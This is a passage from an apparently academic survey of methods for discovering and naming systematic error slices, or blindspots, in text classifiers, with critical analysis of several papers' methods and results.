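The exponent γ controls how much the labels and predictions count. At zero, the method is ordinary clustering of embeddings, and the groups may be unrelated to errors. At high values, groups tend to form around errors, but their members may have less in common. Eyuboglu and colleagues set γ to 10. They advise users to lower it if the groups look incoherent and raise it if the model isn't underperforming on them.

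Domino fits 25 groups to the whole dataset, including groups on which the model does well. It returns the groups whose mix of predictions differs most from their mix of labels. This measure can miss a group on which the model fails, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. If the model calls a group's 50 positive reviews negative and its 50 negative reviews positive, both mixes are half and half even though every prediction is wrong. Domino makes this less likely by starting each group with inputs of mostly one kind, such as positive reviews that the model called negative.

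Including the labels can also produce a group that forms around one kind of error and leaves out similar inputs that the model classified correctly, as in the hypothetical case of the zebra pictures. Accuracy on the group would then be much lower than accuracy on all inputs of that kind. The Spotlight largely avoids this problem because its window includes every nearby review, whether or not the model classified it correctly.

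Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity, but not on text.

### Edisa, a version for text

Hua and colleagues developed Edisa for text classifiers. It needs a trained classifier and a labelled dataset that wasn't used to train it, and it observes three things about each text:

- **The embedding, z.** Edisa first compresses it with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the embeddings vary most.
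- **The predicted probabilities, p.** For a sentiment classifier, these might be 0.1 for positive and 0.9 for negative, written (0.1, 0.9).
- **The error-distance, e.** This is the label minus the predicted probabilities. If the review is in fact positive, its label is (1, 0), so e = (0.9, −0.9). If it is negative, its label is (0, 1), so e = (−0.1, 0.1).

The error-distance records both how wrong the model was and in which direction. Domino treats labels and predictions as categories, whereas all three of Edisa's quantities are continuous, and each slice has a separate Gaussian distribution for each of them. The likelihood of text d together with slice S<sub>j</sub> is a weighted product:

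$$L(d,S_j)=P(S_j)\,P(z\mid S_j)^{\lambda_z}\,P(e\mid S_j)^{\lambda_e}\,P(p\mid S_j)^{\lambda_p}$$

P(S<sub>j</sub>) is the slice's estimated share of the data. The exponents are weights that the user sets, and they can determine which slice a text belongs to. Hua and colleagues use a weight of 0.15 for z. To flag likely errors in new text, they use 0.1 for e and 1 for p, and they swap these two weights to explain known errors.

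Suppose a text's embedding is 100 times as likely under slice 1 as under slice 2, its error-distance is 10 times as likely under slice 2 as under slice 1, and everything else is equal. With the first set of weights, the ratio in favour of slice 1 is 100<sup>0.15</sup> × 10<sup>−0.1</sup>, or about 1.6, so the text goes to slice 1. With the second set, the ratio is 100<sup>0.15</sup> × 10<sup>−1</sup>, or about 0.2, so the text goes to slice 2.

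Nobody knows the slices in advance, so Edisa estimates them by expectation-maximization, a procedure that alternates between two calculations:

1. Given the current estimate of the slices, it computes the probability that each text belongs to each slice. This is L(d, S<sub>j</sub>) divided by the sum of L over all the slices.
2. It re-estimates each slice's share, means and spreads, counting each text in proportion to its probability of belonging there.
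3. It repeats both calculations to increase the total log-likelihood, which is the sum over all texts of log Σ<sub>j</sub> L(d, S<sub>j</sub>).

Each text then goes to the slice with the highest L, and slices with low enough accuracy become error slices. Hua and colleagues used 128 slices when flagging errors. A text can belong to only one slice, so a Spanish review with negated praise could not count towards both a weakness on Spanish and a weakness on negation. They acknowledge this as a limitation.

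For unlabelled text, Edisa can't compute the error-distance because it doesn't know the right answer. It considers every possible label instead and adds up the results:

$$L(t,S_j)=P(S_j)\,P(z\mid S_j)^{\lambda_z}\left(\sum_{e'}P(e'\mid S_j)^{\lambda_e}\right)P(p\mid S_j)^{\lambda_p}$$

For a new review t with probabilities (0.1, 0.9), e′ takes the two values from the example above, (0.9, −0.9) and (−0.1, 0.1). If the highest-scoring slice is an error slice, Edisa flags the review as error-prone. The weight on e is low for flagging because, with a high weight, Edisa relied too much on labels that it would not have later.

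This step also deals with the zebra problem. Membership no longer depends on knowing the correct label, so the flagged texts can include ones that the model got right, which makes their error rate informative. On CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences from linguistics publications, Edisa flagged 38 test sentences, of which BERT had misclassified 24.

Hua and colleagues illustrate systematic errors with two groups of ungrammatical CoLA sentences that a model accepted as grammatical:

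| Misused prepositions | Misused superlatives |
|---|---|
| It is Kim on whom Sandy relies on. | That's the most kind answer that I ever heard. |
| It is Kim whom Sandy relies. | That's a most kind answer that I ever heard. |
| It is on Kim on whom Sandy relies. | That's a kindest answer that I ever heard. |

The correct versions are "It is Kim on whom Sandy relies" and "That's the kindest answer that I ever heard". The table shows the kind of pattern an error slice should reveal, although Hua and colleagues don't say that Edisa grouped these six sentences. They are also an easy case, because three sentences about Kim relying on Sandy, or the reverse, would have similar embeddings whatever was wrong with their grammar. A slice that also contained misused prepositions in sentences about something else would be more impressive.

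### Measuring coherence by geometry

The Spotlight and Domino both look for inputs that are close together, but neither measures how coherent the resulting slice is. Yu and colleagues propose a measure called manifold compactness, which assumes that embeddings lie on or near a curved surface, or manifold, within the larger space. The straight-line distance between two points can then be misleading, just as a straight line through the Earth understates how far a traveller must go between two cities.

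They approximate the surface with a graph that links each input to its k nearest neighbours, with k set to 10. Let q<sub>ij</sub> be 1 if input j is among the ten nearest neighbours of input i, and 0 otherwise. The manifold compactness of a slice S is

$$MC(S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i,j\in S}q_{ij}$$

This is the average number of a member's ten neighbours that are also in the slice. If the 600 reviews with negated praise had seven such neighbours on average, the slice would score 7, whereas 600 reviews chosen at random from the 10,000 would score about 0.6. The score also depends on the size of the slice, and the full set of 10,000 reviews scores 10, the maximum, however varied it is. Scores are therefore only comparable between slices of the same size, and Yu and colleagues hold the size fixed when they compare methods.

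Their search method, MCSD, gives each of the n inputs a weight w<sub>i</sub> between 0 and 1 and maximises

$$\sum_i w_i\ell_i+\lambda\sum_{i,j}w_iw_jq_{ij}\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\sum_i w_i\le\alpha n$$

The first term favours inputs with high losses, the second favours inputs that are linked to one another, and λ sets the balance between them. The user also chooses α, the largest share of the data that the slice may contain. The inputs with the highest weights become the slice. The slice can have an irregular shape because membership depends on links between neighbours rather than distance from one centre.

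Yu and colleagues validated the compactness measure only on images. Compactness rose whenever they narrowed a group of face photographs, for instance from all blond people to blond men. Variance, which relies on straight-line distances, sometimes changed in the wrong direction.

They did test the search method on text once. The task was to decide whether comments in the CivilComments dataset were toxic, the classifier was BERT, and they searched the toxic and non-toxic comments separately. These results are for test comments that the search had not used:

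| Slice found by | Accuracy on toxic comments | Compactness | Accuracy on non-toxic comments | Compactness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCSD | 25.2% | 8.56 | 60.8% | 7.67 |
| Spotlight | 48.6% | 5.10 | 91.0% | 7.33 |
| Domino | 56.1% | 5.98 | 87.9% | 6.55 |
| All comments of that class | 61.2% | – | 90.9% | – |

MCSD's high compactness is unsurprising, since compactness is part of what it maximises. The low accuracy is better evidence that it found a real weakness.

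To find out what the toxic slice contained, Yu and colleagues gave ChatGPT ten comments from it and ten from all the toxic comments. ChatGPT described the first ten as critical of conservatism and supportive of marginalised groups. The researchers checked and agreed that most comments in the slice were positive about minorities. They concluded that BERT tends to classify such comments as harmless even when they are offensive. The description is loose, however, and one of the printed excerpts mocks a liberal leader's intelligence.

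The 25.2% figure also covers only toxic comments. If BERT labels nearly every comment of this kind harmless, it is right about the harmless ones, so its accuracy on all comments of this kind could be much higher.

### Clusters of confident errors

A developer can send low-confidence answers to a person for checking, but this doesn't catch errors that a model makes with high confidence, which researchers call "unknown unknowns". *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data* (Lippmann, Spaan and Yang, 2024) counts an error as an unknown unknown if the model's confidence is at least 0.65. This is a fairly low threshold for a choice between two labels, where confidence in the chosen label can't fall below 0.5. The paper describes blind spots as areas of the feature space where such errors cluster.

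They rely on earlier studies for the claim that confident errors cluster and do not test it themselves. A direct test would check whether a confident error has more confident errors among its nearest neighbours than a random text does. Their experiments instead test whether someone who sees a few of these errors can work out what others will look like.

The researchers trained BERT and Llama 2, an open-weight language model from 2023, on three tasks, including sentiment in IMDb film reviews. They altered the texts slightly to provoke more errors, for example by replacing "haphazard" with "thoughtless" in a negative review. Crowdworkers or GPT-3.5 then suggested why the model had failed, proposed a different weakness it might have, and wrote new labelled examples of both. The researchers added these examples to the training data, increasing it by 2%, and retrained the models.

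On average, confident errors fell by 22% with GPT-3.5's examples and by 16% with the crowdworkers', while accuracy changed by no more than about a point. For BERT on altered film reviews, GPT-3.5's examples reduced the number of confident errors from 1,882 to 1,241. Adding known errors with their correct labels reduced it only to 1,732. This suggests that many of the errors had something in common that GPT-3.5 could at least partly describe.

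Many of these errors would not occur in ordinary use, though. BERT was 94.8% accurate on the 12,500 unaltered test reviews, so it made about 645 errors on them, counting errors at every level of confidence. At least 65% of the 1,882 errors must therefore have come from the alterations.

Lippmann and colleagues also planted a blindspot in a simpler model by training it on film reviews after removing those that contained any of 600 chosen negative words. After retraining, its confident errors on altered reviews fell by 81%, compared with 31% for a model that had lost a similar number of reviews at random. But they fell by 55% for a model trained on the full set, so much of the gain may be unrelated to the planted gap. The researchers wrote the hypotheses knowing which words they had chosen. The experiment shows that their method can repair a known gap, which is easier than finding an unknown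 one.

### Whether the region is in the model or in the method

The main objection to the region view is that a region exists only relative to an embedding and a way of grouping points, so different choices can give different regions. Eyuboglu and colleagues kept Domino's clustering and changed only the embedding. For photographs, embeddings from CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text, recovered known weak slices with accuracy nearly 15 percentage points higher than embeddings from the classifier's own last layer.

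One reason to distrust the last layer in particular is that a classifier computes its answer from that layer, so texts with nearly identical embeddings get nearly identical answers. If it misclassifies a review that says "hardly a triumph" as praise, the review's embedding probably lies among those of reviews that really are praise, most of which the model classifies correctly. The errors may then be too spread out to form a region of high loss. d'Eon and colleagues raise a similar concern about a model that tells land birds from water birds by the background. Its embedding would mostly describe backgrounds, so a window could do little to separate the kinds of bird.

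The blindspots found also depend on the grouping method. In an earlier version of their paper, d'Eon and colleagues compared the Spotlight with an ordinary mixture model on the Amazon reviews. Two of the mixture model's 20 clusters had a higher average loss than the first spotlight but contained fewer reviews. Which of these regions is the worst blindspot depends on how much weight size should get relative to average loss.

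Edisa's results also change with its settings. Hua and colleagues varied the number of dimensions left after compression and the weight on the embedding, using BERT on CoLA and on QNLI, where the task is to judge whether a sentence answers a question:

| Dimensions | Weight on embedding | CoLA: flagged | CoLA: share misclassified | QNLI: flagged | QNLI: share misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
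| 128 | 0.15 | 38 | 63% | 313 | 60% |
| 64 | 0.15 | 78 | 44% | 290 | 60% |
| 256 | 0.15 | 4 | 25% | 297 | 56% |
| 1,024 (no compression) | 0.15 | 1 | 0% | 229 | 54% |
| 128 | 0.05 | 39 | 46% | 232 | 63% |
| 128 | 1 | 1 | 0% | 111 | 59% |

On CoLA, the number of flagged sentences ranges from 1 to 78. The first row looks best partly because Hua and colleagues tuned the settings on other CoLA sentences. The QNLI results vary much less, perhaps because that dataset is larger.

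The inputs in a region may also share nothing that anyone can describe. When d'Eon and colleagues applied the Spotlight to a question-answering model, it highlighted questions about packet switching and civil disobedience, but they found little structure beyond these broad topics. When they applied it to chest X-rays, they lacked the radiology training to judge whether some of the regions were meaningful.

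Defenders of the view can reply that a real weakness should turn up under more than one method, and sometimes it does. GEORGE, an older method that clusters each class separately, also produced an Amazon cluster with many Spanish reviews. Yu and colleagues tried three image embeddings on photographs of blond people and found slices with accuracies between 29% and 34%, compared with 76% for the whole class. They did not repeat this check on text. Such agreement is good evidence, and a region that appears under only one embedding deserves more suspicion.

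Rules depend on a choice of attributes too, but a written rule still picks out the same texts after the model is retrained. Retraining can rearrange the classifier's last layer, so a window may then pick out different texts. A separate, fixed embedding avoids this problem and is also the practical option for commercial models whose internal layers are hidden, but its neighbourhoods reflect how another model organises the texts.

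A region that nobody can describe can still be useful. A company could send every text that Edisa flags to a human reviewer without knowing what the texts have in common. Repairing the classifier is harder, because someone has to know what sort of examples to collect. Once d'Eon and colleagues recognised the Spanish reviews, they could suggest using the model only on English text, but they had no comparable suggestion for the question-answering model.

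## The view that a blindspot is a group people can name

d'Eon and colleagues could act on their first region because anyone can recognise a review in Spanish. Plumb and colleagues make this kind of recognition part of the definition. On their view, a set of inputs that nobody can describe isn't a blindspot, however badly the model does on it.

### The definition, and what changes with text

Plumb and colleagues wrote their definition for image classifiers. Given a classifier f and a set of labelled images D, a blindspot Ψ is a coherent subset of D for which

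$$p(f,\Psi)\ll p(f,D\setminus\Psi)$$

Here p is a measure of performance, such as accuracy, and D∖Ψ is all the other images. A set is coherent if its members share a concept that people can understand, which rules out a random sample of misclassified images.

This leaves a lot to judgement. The symbol ≪ means "much less than" but doesn't specify how much, and coherence has no formula. Manifold compactness is one substitute for coherence, but people may still be unable to make sense of a compact slice. Yu and colleagues are also less strict than Plumb and colleagues, who don't count an incoherent set as a blindspot. In Yu and colleagues' problem statement, the loss on a slice must exceed the overall loss by a set amount, and coherence is only a reason to prefer one slice to another, "for convenience of interpretation".

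The same formula applies to text, but coherence is harder to judge there. Someone can see at a glance that most of fifty photographs contain snow, but has to read fifty reviews one at a time to find what they have in common. Rajani and colleagues give the lack of visual features as one reason error analysis is difficult for text, and they used an image generator to make pictures for their groups of reviews.

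There are also too many ways to name a group of texts. Reviews can be grouped by topic, length, tone, grammar or any word they contain. Anyone can understand the phrase "reviews that contain 'gossamer'", but whether those reviews form a coherent group depends on how much the members must have in common, and Plumb and colleagues don't settle this.

### What people can do with a name

The case for requiring a name is practical. Developers can use the name to choose which examples to collect for a repair. It can also help people decide whether to use a model in the first place, when they usually have only the input to go on.

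Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, study names for this purpose. A description such as "linear equations in one variable" becomes advice not to use the model for such problems. They propose two measures of whether a group G is worth teaching people about:

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\text{errors in }G}{\text{all errors}},\qquad \text{error ratio}=\frac{\text{errors in }G}{\text{correct answers in }G}$$

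Negated praise has a coverage of 120/800, or 15%, and an error ratio of 120/480, or 0.25. The "gossamer" reviews have the same error ratio but a coverage of only 0.6%, so a warning about them would prevent few errors. In their experiments, Stringham and colleagues require an error ratio of at least 0.5, or at least one wrong answer in three. Neither slice reaches that threshold, though the researchers accept that a lower one may suit medicine or a highly accurate model.

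They then checked whether such groups exist, using 4,900 school maths problems already sorted by educational standard. Leaving aside one standard with 0% accuracy, GPT-3.5 Turbo had five standards above the threshold, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o, a stronger model, had one, which accounted for 11.2% of its errors. Both models are now old, and if the trend continued, current models would have fewer groups that are both large and this error-prone, at least on school maths.

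People can also misapply a name. Stringham and colleagues asked 20 people whether they would use GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer each of 20 multiple-choice questions, taught them descriptions of its strengths and weaknesses, then asked again about the same questions. Eighteen of the 20 became better at anticipating its failures, though some of the improvement could come from seeing the questions twice, since everyone received the teaching. Their accuracy at anticipating failures rose from 60% to 92% on elementary mathematics, but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. In the two subjects where accuracy fell, the participants seem to have matched questions to descriptions that didn't clearly apply.

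### SEAL asks a language model for the name

Reading every cluster takes a long time, so SEAL, a tool built by Rajani and colleagues, uses a language model instead. It takes the texts on which the classifier has the highest loss, roughly the top 2%, and clusters them by their embeddings. It divides n high-loss texts into about √(n/2) clusters, so 400 reviews would make around 14. SEAL then gives GPT-3 the texts in each cluster and asks for a short, precise label based on their topics or concepts.

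For groups of more than 25 texts, GPT-3 often produced labels such as "customer reviews of products", which are accurate but useless. SEAL therefore splits large groups until each has fewer than 25 texts. Rajani and colleagues discarded the generic labels that remained, then measured accuracy on all the reviews in the evaluation set that matched a label, including those the classifier got right, which avoids the problem of the zebra pictures.

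| Classifier and dataset | Label from GPT-3 | Reviews | Accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT on Yelp | Movie theater reviews | 231 | 85% | 95% |
| ALBERT on Yelp | Waterfront business reviews | 11 | 72% | 95% |
| DistilBERT on Amazon | Eragon book reviews | 28 | 67% | 89% |
| DistilBERT on IMDb | Reviews of movies starring "Bill" | 644 | 79% | 86% |
| DistilBERT on IMDb | Reviews of mystery movies | 72 | 75% | 86% |

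The waterfront group has the largest gap in the table but only three errors. In the "Bill" group, DistilBERT misclassified about 135 of 644 reviews, compared with about 90 expected at the overall error rate. A difference of 45 errors would be unlikely to arise by chance in a single group, but SEAL examined many groups, which makes such a difference more likely. There is also no obvious reason why an actor called Bill would make a review harder to classify.

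Asking for topics may be part of the problem, because a classifier can fail for reasons unrelated to topic. The most convincing model weakness reported in the paper comes from a case study in which a user explores the clusters by eye. ALBERT did badly on Yelp reviews by customers who had expected a place to be bad and then liked it. These reviews could be about restaurants, dentists or anything else, so a topic label would miss what they share. Rajani and colleagues say they did not test SEAL's labels on tasks that depend on semantic phenomena or function words, and negated praise involves both.

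### DISCERN checks whether the name fits

SEAL accepts the first usable label. Menon and Srivastava (2024), in *DISCERN*, add a second language model that checks whether a description fits the cluster and leaves out other texts. Their method works as follows:

1. It separates the validation texts by their correct label and clusters each class by embedding. Clusters usually have 10 to 60 members. It keeps those on which the classifier's error rate is above its overall rate.
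2. An explainer, GPT-3.5 Turbo, reads texts from one cluster and writes a one-line description of what they share.
3. An evaluator, the open-weight model Mixtral, reads individual texts from inside and outside the cluster and answers yes or no to whether the description fits each one.
4. The description passes if it fits more than 80% of the cluster and less than 20% of the other texts. Otherwise the explainer sees which outside texts it wrongly covered and writes a narrower one, for up to five rounds.

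Menon and Srivastava use different models to write and check the descriptions, so that the explainer doesn't evaluate its own output. Once a description passes the check, they have GPT-3.5 Turbo use it to write new training examples, then retrain the classifier on the enlarged dataset.

A description can pass this test even if most of the texts it fits are outside the cluster, because the cluster is much smaller than the rest of the data. Suppose a cluster has 40 texts and 360 other texts have the same correct label. A description that fits 33 of the 40 and 71 of the 360 meets both thresholds, but 71 of the 104 texts it fits are outside the cluster. The test also ignores the classifier's errors, so passing it doesn't show that the classifier does badly on the other texts the description fits.

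The printed examples support this. One cluster contains technology news about a court striking down an internet law, the regulation of internet phone calls, and cities that build their own broadband networks. The refined description, which mentions debates over "legal and regulatory issues in the internet and technology sectors", fits these well. Another cluster's description calls its questions historical and entertainment-related, but one of them asks what Peugeot manufactures. A third description is about combating price gouging during the Covid pandemic. The tweets shown with it are about the Reserve Bank losing control of the economy, extra costs for people on social assistance, and food rationing.

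### How much the descriptions improved the classifiers

Menon and Srivastava tested DISCERN on TREC, a set of questions sorted into six types, on AG News, where the task is to assign articles to a category, and on tweets about Covid labelled by sentiment. They trained the classifiers on only 500 to 4,000 texts to imitate a shortage of data. For comparison, they had GPT-3.5 Turbo write new examples from the cluster's texts alone, and from the explainer's first, unrefined description. These are average accuracies over five runs, after adding 1,000 examples:

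| Classifier and dataset | Before | No description | First description | Refined description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, TREC | 58.5% | 78.0% | 79.0% | 79.2% |
| DistilBERT, AG News | 75.8% | 80.7% | 81.0% | 83.4% |
| DistilBERT, Covid | 47.7% | 48.1% | 48.6% | 49.1% |
| RoBERTa, TREC | 70.9% | 85.3% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| RoBERTa, AG News | 41.2% | 62.0% | 64.3% | 67.0% |
| RoBERTa, Covid | 55.1% | 46.5% | 48.1% | 47.6% |

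DistilBERT gained almost 21 points on TREC, but 19.5 of those came from adding examples written without any description. The refined description added about one point there and just under three on AG News, the only dataset where its advantage over the alternatives was statistically significant for DistilBERT. RoBERTa's gains on AG News look large partly because it started with 500 training texts, so adding 1,000 tripled its data. With only 500 new examples, RoBERTa did worse there with refined descriptions than with no description (55.4% against 58.9%), although the results varied so much between runs that the difference may be noise.

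On the Covid tweets, all three kinds of new example lowered RoBERTa's accuracy, by 7.5 points with refined descriptions and by 8.7 with none. Menon and Srivastava leave this result out of the RoBERTa table in the main text, where they write that the improvements generalize across models, and give the full results in the appendix. Unreliable sentiment labels on the generated tweets are a plausible explanation, but they don't investigate the cause.

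The improvement was larger within the clusters. DistilBERT's median error rate in the weak TREC clusters fell from 100% to zero with refined descriptions, and to 3% with no description. In the weak Covid clusters it fell from 73% to 28% with refined descriptions, 31% with no description and 41% with the first description, so a poor description can be worse than none. Menon and Srivastava say they measured performance on the validation set, which also supplied the clusters and the texts that GPT-3.5 Turbo imitated, so all these gains may be larger than they would be on new text.

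A sentence may carry more information than a keyword. In a comparison based on the approach of Hua and colleagues, Menon and Srivastava assigned a keyword to each cluster and generated examples from the keyword. With this method, DistilBERT scored lower than with refined descriptions on TREC (75.7%) and AG News (80.8%), but slightly higher on Covid (49.3%).

The value of refinement also seems to depend on the explainer. With GPT-4 as the explainer instead of GPT-3.5 Turbo, DistilBERT reached 81.1% on TREC with the first description and 79.6% with the refined one. On AG News the two were nearly equal, at 86.4% and 86.9%. A stronger model may write a good enough description the first time. If so, refinement would matter less with the models of 2026 than it did in 2024.

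The user study is more direct evidence that names help. Menon and Srivastava showed 24 people either texts from a weak cluster or DISCERN's description of it. Each person then judged whether each of six new texts belonged to the cluster. Those who had the description were right 79.2% of the time, compared with 62.5% for those who saw example texts. If the two groups were the same size, that is 57 correct judgements out of 72, against 45. The description group was also slightly faster, at 177 seconds against 185, and rated the information as more helpful. But judging whether a text belongs to a cluster is easier than predicting whether the classifier will get it wrong.

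### Whether language models find the right name

SEAL and DISCERN had no correct group names to check their descriptions against. Stringham and colleagues had such names because their maths problems were labelled with educational standards and their other questions with subjects. They treated the groups with an error ratio above 0.5 as the right answers, and had another model, o3-mini, score how closely each method's descriptions matched them, from 1 (no match) to 5 (a perfect match).

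The simplest method was to give GPT-4o all the errors at once and ask what they had in common. Its average scores ranged from 2.9 to 4.5, depending on the dataset and the model that had made the errors. IntegrAI, an earlier method that clusters embeddings and then refines a description using counterexamples, scored between 2.4 and 3.1. The researchers interpret a 4 as a description that covers the group in enough detail, and a 3 as one that often omits something important and can mislead.

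This raises a doubt about SEAL and DISCERN, which also cluster first. If the clusters don't match the groups on which the model fails, even a good description of a cluster describes the wrong group. The result doesn't rule out clustering, since another clustering method slightly outscored the simple prompt on one dataset. The method that showed GPT-4o the correct answers alongside the errors usually scored lower than the simple prompt.

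### Letting a person confirm who belongs

A person can also decide which errors belong together. In active slice discovery, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2025, a program picks a text that may belong to a slice and an annotator says whether it does. The program learns from each answer and picks the next text, often the one it classifies with the least confidence. This produces a slicing function that can sort the remaining texts.

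Zhang and colleagues tested this on Jigsaw, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, using the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B to represent each comment. The program identified slices based on identity, such as comments that concern women or Christians, with high accuracy after a few hundred answers. Slices based on reactions were much harder, and for "disagree" and "sad" the program did not improve significantly with fewer than 1,000 answers. They suggest that the identity slices share similar words, whereas the "disagree" comments have little vocabulary in common.

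A different learning program did better on "disagree", reaching 85.8% accuracy with 250 labelled comments out of 12,504, though it needed careful tuning. Accuracy here is the share of comments correctly classified as inside or outside the slice. It is hard to judge without knowing the slice's size, because a program that put every comment outside the slice would still be right about all the comments that belong there.

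The slices already had names before the experiment began, and the experiment did not test whether a toxicity classifier does worse on them. The results show how little it takes for a program to learn a group that people already have in mind. For a name-based definition, the contrast between the slices matters more than the accuracy, because the members of the "disagree" slice were not easy to pick out even though "disagree" is an ordinary word.

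### Concepts from inside the model

All of these methods name groups of texts. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) starts with concepts that the model represents. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Another language model reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and gives the feature a label, such as "Cooking time durations in recipe instructions". The list for Llama 3.1 8B has about 65,000 features.

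Each feature, or concept, c then gets a score on each benchmark. If m(i) is the model's mark on question i, from 0 to 1, and s<sub>c</sub>(i) is the average activation of the concept over the question's tokens, the score is

$$\chi_c=\frac{\sum_i m(i)\,s_c(i)}{\sum_i s_c(i)}$$

This score is the model's average mark, weighted by how active the concept is on each question. If a concept has an activation of 0.6 on a question the model gets wrong and 0.2 on one it gets right, the score is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Questions can belong to a slice to different degrees, so there is no need to set a cutoff for membership. Bohacek and colleagues average the scores across benchmarks and call a concept a "model gap" if the result is close to zero.

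Unlike Plumb and colleagues' definition, that criterion doesn't compare the concept with anything else, and it sets no minimum number of questions. If a concept is active on only one question and the model gets it wrong, the concept scores zero and counts as a gap. This may help explain why the paper reports more than 8,000 gaps for Llama beyond those in an existing set of tests. The lists for some other models are more credible because they include only concepts that are active in at least five benchmarks and 50 questions.

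Across ten benchmarks of facts, maths, reasoning and bias, Llama's weakest concepts included dates, palindromes, the addition operator and "The assistant needs to politely reject or redirect inappropriate requests". Its strongest included programming loops and expressions of commitment to help. Bohacek and colleagues take this as a sign of sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of accuracy. But most of the benchmarks don't test refusals. The refusal concept's low score means that Llama answered badly on questions where that concept was active, which could happen without Llama being bad at refusing.

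The scores are stable. When the researchers repeated the analysis 100 times, each time leaving out a random 20% of the questions, the scores had a standard deviation of only 0.014. When they analysed Llama's results using features from a different model, Gemma 2 2B, they found similar themes but different individual concepts. They acknowledge that a concept may score badly because it is active on the hardest questions, and that the method can't find a weakness involving a concept the model doesn't represent. The second limit is serious, since a model might fail on a kind of input because it doesn't distinguish that kind from others.

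They tested one concept further with an experiment. Qwen3-4B scored low on "Foreign languages, names", so they wrote a logic problem about two people and ran it ten times with the people unnamed and ten times with the names Omar and Mahmoud. The model was right eight times without names and three times with them. This is worth investigating, but a difference at least that large would occur about 7% of the time by chance, and all 20 runs used one problem. The comparison also can't separate the effect of foreign names from the effect of names in general, because no version used names such as John and Peter.

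### Failures that have no name

The main objection to this view is that a model can fail systematically on inputs for which people have no concept. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people and machines divide the world into different concepts. They point to cases where changing one meaningless word in a prompt drastically alters a model's response, for reasons nobody can yet explain. If a classifier failed on a recurring group of texts for such a reason, the errors would affect its users even if nobody could describe the group.

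The strength of this objection depends partly on what counts as a name. Hewitt and colleagues accept that ordinary words may be enough to describe any concept at length, but they consider such descriptions too cumbersome and propose new words instead. They cite research in which four leading grandmasters learned concepts that were new to them from the play of AlphaZero, a chess program. So people can sometimes learn to recognise a group before they have a word for it. But this evidence is about good chess moves, and it doesn't establish that people could learn every pattern in a text classifier's errors.

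Whether a group can be named also depends on who is naming it. d'Eon and colleagues couldn't interpret some regions of chest X-rays, but a radiologist might have named them at once. It would be odd to say that those regions became blindspots only when a radiologist named them. It makes more sense to say that the failure was already there and that a name is required only for certain uses, such as collecting new examples or warning people. A developer who needs to do those things can reasonably insist on a name, but its length matters little as long as different people apply it to new texts in the same way.

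### Names that miss the cause

A name can also describe a slice perfectly without identifying why the model fails there. Suppose most of the negated praise in the film reviews occurs in very long reviews, and the model fails because of their length. "Negated praise" would still correctly describe slice A, and the model's accuracy on the slice would still be 80%. But a developer who added hundreds of short sentences like "hardly a triumph" to the training data would probably see little improvement.

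The "Bill" reviews may be a real case of this, and SEAL produced others. It gave some groups names such as "trashy movies" and "terrible food", although the dataset labeled their reviews positive. Rajani and colleagues found that the names were accurate, but the classifier needed no repair because it was right and many of the dataset's labels were wrong.

Familiar names make this kind of mistake easier. Hewitt and colleagues discuss a "sentiment neuron", a unit inside a language model that OpenAI researchers found to correlate reasonably well with the sentiment of a text. The name encourages people to assume that the unit matches the human idea of sentiment and to overlook the cases where it doesn't. Bohacek and colleagues found a similar case when "Image contrast adjustments in photo editing and computer vision" appeared among the weak concepts of Llama 3.1 8B, which can't process images.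 The feature with that name responded to text about image editing.

Errors that fit under one name can have different causes. *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026) classes novel misspellings as random errors because they differ from one another and have no single root cause. But "reviews with unusual misspellings" is a clear group, and a classifier might well do worse on it. If it did, the group would be a blindspot by Plumb and colleagues' definition, even if no single repair could fix it. Errors with the same cause can also fall under different names. Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, note that a wrong answer on a reasoning test may come from bad formatting, a slip in calculation or a fault in the dataset. A group called "reasoning problems" would put these together, although the formatting errors might have more in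 common with errors on other tests.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeLLM*, try to group errors by how the model fails instead of by subject. For each wrong answer, GPT-5.2 describes the mistake, and the program clusters the failures using both the question and this description. Because a cluster can still mix several mechanisms or reflect a coincidence, they choose its name by taking failures from its edge and pairing each with the most similar question that the model answered correctly. If a model misclassified "I can't say I enjoyed it" but got "I didn't enjoy it" right, "negation" would be too broad a name. But those two sentences differ in wording, length and directness, so the pair can suggest a cause without establishing which difference matters.

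## The view that a blindspot is a failure with a known cause

On this view, a blindspot is a failure that someone can trace to a cause. A developer can start from something the task requires, such as understanding negation, or from a shortcut the model may have learned, and write inputs that test for it, instead of starting from errors the model has already made.

The main argument for working this way is that a test set can only reveal failures on the inputs it contains. Ribeiro and colleagues found that 18% of the film-review sentences in a standard sentiment test contain negation. BERT classified 91.5% of those correctly, compared with 92.7% of all the sentences, so anyone searching the test set for weak slices would have missed negation. Yet BERT failed on 85% of the sentences the researchers built on the pattern of "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't".

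Experienced testers often begin with a suspicion of this kind. In *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) watched six researchers look for failures in a sentiment classifier while a language model wrote test sentences for them. One remembered earlier findings about negation and tested that. Another asked for clearly positive and clearly negative sentences, and when the classifier got those right, asked for slightly positive ones.

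### Shortcuts that come from the data

The best-studied shortcuts are in natural language inference. The model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither (the "neutral" label). To build SNLI and MNLI, two large datasets for this task, researchers gave crowdworkers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis for each label.

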